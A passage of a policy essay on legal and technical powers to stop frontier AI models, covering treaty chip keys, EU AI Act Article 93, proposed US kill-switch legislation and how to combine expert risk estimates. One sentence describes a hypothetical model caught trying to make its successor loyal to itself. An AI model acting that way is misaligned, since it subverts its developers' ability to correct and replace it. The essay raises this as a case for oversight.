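States could also stop each other's systems directly. Finke describes a scenario in which treaty parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. For example, a chip might run only with a digital authorisation that every party has signed and that expires after a week. If either the United States or China refused to sign the next one, the other's chips would stop within days.

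The American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963 are a partial precedent. They could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key, so either country could prevent a launch without first persuading an international body.

Keys would make a treaty much easier to enforce. Without them, Finke expects great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. With keys, a country that caught a rival cheating could stop the rival's registered chips instead of racing. If the rival retaliated by withholding its own key, both countries would stop, which is much safer than both speeding up.

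The main danger is that states would stop each other for bad reasons, such as a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. If each of two states had an independent 5% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be just under 10%. With ten states it would be about 40%. A larger group could require three states to agree before the chips stopped, but with only two states, either each can stop the other alone or the accused has a veto.

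Negotiators could limit the damage by putting locks only on chips used for training, so that a dispute wouldn't shut down hospital software. But the locks would have to withstand a government with physical access to the chips, and engineers have not yet built reliable ones. Locks also wouldn't affect secret chips that never had one.

### Powers in force and proposed

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

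The process has several of the safeguards that were missing in the Fable 5 case. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and a scientific panel can warn the Commission of risks. The Commission may also talk to the company before asking for anything. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, though the decision normally stays in force during the case.

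The power to withdraw a model applies only to the European market, so a company could keep selling the model elsewhere. Article 93 doesn't mention training or internal use. The Commission can also require measures to reduce serious risks, which might affect how a company uses a model internally. But a company could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model the company had never sold in Europe.

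In June, Amodei proposed giving the United States government the power to block dangerous models, days before his company received the Commerce order. Under the proposal, which Anthropic supports, a qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed that a model was unacceptably risky, the government could block it or reverse its release. The government could not use the power for any other purpose, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

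Testing for automated research is a good start, but a power that covers only "deployment" might still let a company use the model for that research. Legislators could fix this by defining deployment to include internal use. Amodei's November outline goes further by letting the government block risky training. Washington has shown little interest so far. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the June ideas as going far beyond anything being seriously considered at the time. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's later proposals.

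On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

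Those triggers would make the power hard to abuse, but they would usually come too late to prevent the harm. The bill also seems to apply mainly to models in commercial use. Tom's Hardware reports that it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and that the department could act when a *deployed* model caused catastrophic harm. So it is unclear whether the department could have shut down OpenAI's prototype, which earned nothing.

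A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to turn off its main product. The appeal process is better designed. According to PolicyRisk, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could then go to court. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had an official answer about Fable 5 in about a week.

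### Discretion and uniform limits

Each of these powers depends on someone judging that a model is too dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that a government can abuse such judgements more easily than a limit that applies equally to every company. Corruption is also easier to prove under a uniform limit. An auditor can show that a company used 10% of its compute for research when the limit was 5%, but nobody can prove that an assessor who estimated a 0.8% risk really believed it was 2%.

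The Fable 5 case is a good reason to take the warning seriously. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, since two weeks later the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had a much better relationship. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and without a public standard nobody outside the government could tell whether the difference was fair.

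Uniform limits can't fully replace judgement. A company could obey a compute cap and still release a model that helped people make biological weapons. The AI Futures Project describes a hypothetical company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. Slowing down would probably help, but the company most needs to stop using that model until it has a solution. So governments have a strong case for using uniform limits to set the general pace and reserving discretionary stops for emergencies.

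How a regulator combines expert estimates also affects how easily someone can abuse them. The AI Futures Project would average them. Suppose the ceiling on a company's monthly risk is 1%, and five assessors with equal weights estimate that risk at 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 10%. The average is about 2.5%, so one biased assessor could stop the company, whereas the median of 0.6% would let it continue. But if the fifth assessor found a real danger that the others missed, the median would hide it. A regulator could use the median for routine decisions and investigate any estimate far above the rest.

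A law could let officials stop a model immediately in an emergency, but make the order expire after, say, 14 days unless they persuaded a judge to extend it. Officials would have to give the company their evidence in writing, with anything that might help attackers in a confidential version, and run the same tests on comparable models. Under those rules, officials would have had to try Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 before they could keep Fable 5 offline for a third week.
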